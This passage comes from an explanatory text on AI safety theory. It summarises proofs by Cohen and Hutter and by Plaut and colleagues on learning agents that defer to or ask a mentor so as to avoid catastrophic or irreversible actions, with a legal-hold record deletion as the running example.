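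The huge set includes a precise version of "none of these". For every kind of event that the guarantee covers, there is a model that matches the real world except that all reward stops permanently once the event happens. Until then, this model predicts as well as the true one, so no evidence can count against it. If $\beta$ is high enough, the model stays among those the agent considers, and any plan that would cause the event has a worst case of zero. The agent then chooses another plan or defers.

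Cohen and Hutter prove that the agent will never be the first to cause the event, with probability at least

$$1 - \frac{1-\beta}{c\,w},$$

where $w$ is the initial probability of the true model and $c$ is the probability of the pessimistic model relative to it. If both are 0.01, a 99% guarantee requires $\beta = 0.999999$. The designers don't have to describe the event or even know about it, which is a direct answer to the second premise.

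The agent also learns to earn at least as much reward as the mentor would from any point the agent reaches, and sometimes more. If the mentor flips a coin to choose between an action worth 1 and another worth ½, the agent comes to favour the first. The chance that it defers to the mentor falls towards zero over time, but Cohen and Hutter give no limit on the total number of questions and no finite time by which the agent will match the mentor.

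The guarantee depends on three further conditions:

- The true model must be in the set.
- The agent must be able to tell from its own observations and actions that the event has happened. If nothing it sees shows which records are under a hold, no model can stop the reward when it deletes one. The agent would still treat its first deletion of any kind as new, but once the mentor had deleted an ordinary record, deletion would have a precedent.
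- The mentor must not cause the event, because the guarantee covers only what the agent does itself.

### Asking when a situation is unfamiliar

*Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) relies on similarity instead of any model of the world. At each step, the agent can act or ask a mentor what to do. Its goal is to avoid catastrophe at every step, which is hard because small risks compound. An agent that is 99.9% safe at each step has only a 37% chance of getting through 1,000 steps without a catastrophe.

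They assume that what is safe in one situation is nearly as safe in a similar one. Let $\mu(x, y)$ be the chance of avoiding catastrophe when the agent takes action $y$ in situation $x$, and let $m(x)$ be the mentor's action there. For any other situation $x'$, they assume

$$|\mu(x, m(x)) - \mu(x, m(x'))| \le L\,\lVert x - x'\rVert,$$

so reusing the mentor's answer from $x'$ adds a risk of at most $L$ times the distance between the two situations.

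This assumption isn't enough by itself. Suppose the possible situations fall into many small regions, each with its own right answer, so that an agent that asks in one learns nothing about the others. If the agent asks less and less often, it will have to guess in most regions. Each wrong guess adds only a little risk, but together they make catastrophe almost certain, even if the mentor would have been perfectly safe. Plaut and colleagues prove that this can happen to any agent whose rate of asking falls to zero.

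The outcome is better if the mentor's behaviour follows a pattern simple enough to learn. The agent starts with a known set of possible patterns, asks the mentor at random moments, and gives less weight to patterns that predicted the wrong answer. Before it acts on a pattern, it looks for a similar situation in which the mentor took the same action. If it finds none close enough, it asks. In both cases the agent decides to ask without estimating how much the answer is worth, so the first premise doesn't apply to it.

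Over a long enough time, both the extra risk compared with the mentor and the rate of asking fall to zero. The number of questions over $T$ steps grows no faster than about $T^{(4n+1)/(4n+2)}$, where $n$ is the number of features that describe a situation. The table shows this bound as a share of the steps, ignoring logarithms and constants.

| Features | 1 million steps | 1 billion steps |
|---|---|---|
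| 1 | 10% | 3% |
| 2 | 25% | 13% |
| 10 | 72% | 61% |
| 100 | 97% | 95% |

The formula gives an upper limit, so an agent might ask much less in practice. But for a task with many features, the proof does not rule out an agent asking at almost every step for a very long time.

Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, extend the result from avoiding catastrophe to doing the task well when mistakes can be permanent. They illustrate the difficulty with two untried actions that an agent can't tell apart without help, one leading to high reward forever and the other to low reward. They prove that, given a mentor and the similarity assumption, an agent's average shortfall and its rate of asking can both fall to zero, even if it never meets the same situation twice.

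They measure the shortfall against what the mentor would have earned from the same starting point. Cohen and Hutter's comparison starts wherever the agent has ended up, so an agent that had already ruined everything could still match the mentor from then on. (Their separate guarantee about new events is meant to prevent such a disaster.)

A legal hold could break the similarity assumption. If two records look identical to the agent, the distance between them is zero, even if a hold makes one of them unsafe to delete. The agent would treat the held record as familiar and delete it without asking. As with side effects, adding a column for holds to the database would help, because the first held record might then look unfamiliar enough for the agent to ask.

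### A requirement that neither side has thought of

The agent would then ask the manager, who may not know about the hold either. All the approaches above need someone who knows about the requirement or at least acts in line with it. Plaut and colleagues promise only that the agent will become nearly as safe as its mentor, and suggest that it may be better to avoid a high-stakes application if no safe mentor exists. In the interview about the smart elevator, the customer could not have helped as a mentor on certification.

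Karni and Vierø give an example of a risk that even the experts didn't know about. During the French attempt to build the Panama Canal, doctors stood the legs of hospital beds in bowls of water to keep ants off the beds. Mosquitoes that carried yellow fever bred in the water. If an assistant had asked whether the bowls were safe, the doctors would have said yes, because nobody there knew how the disease spread.
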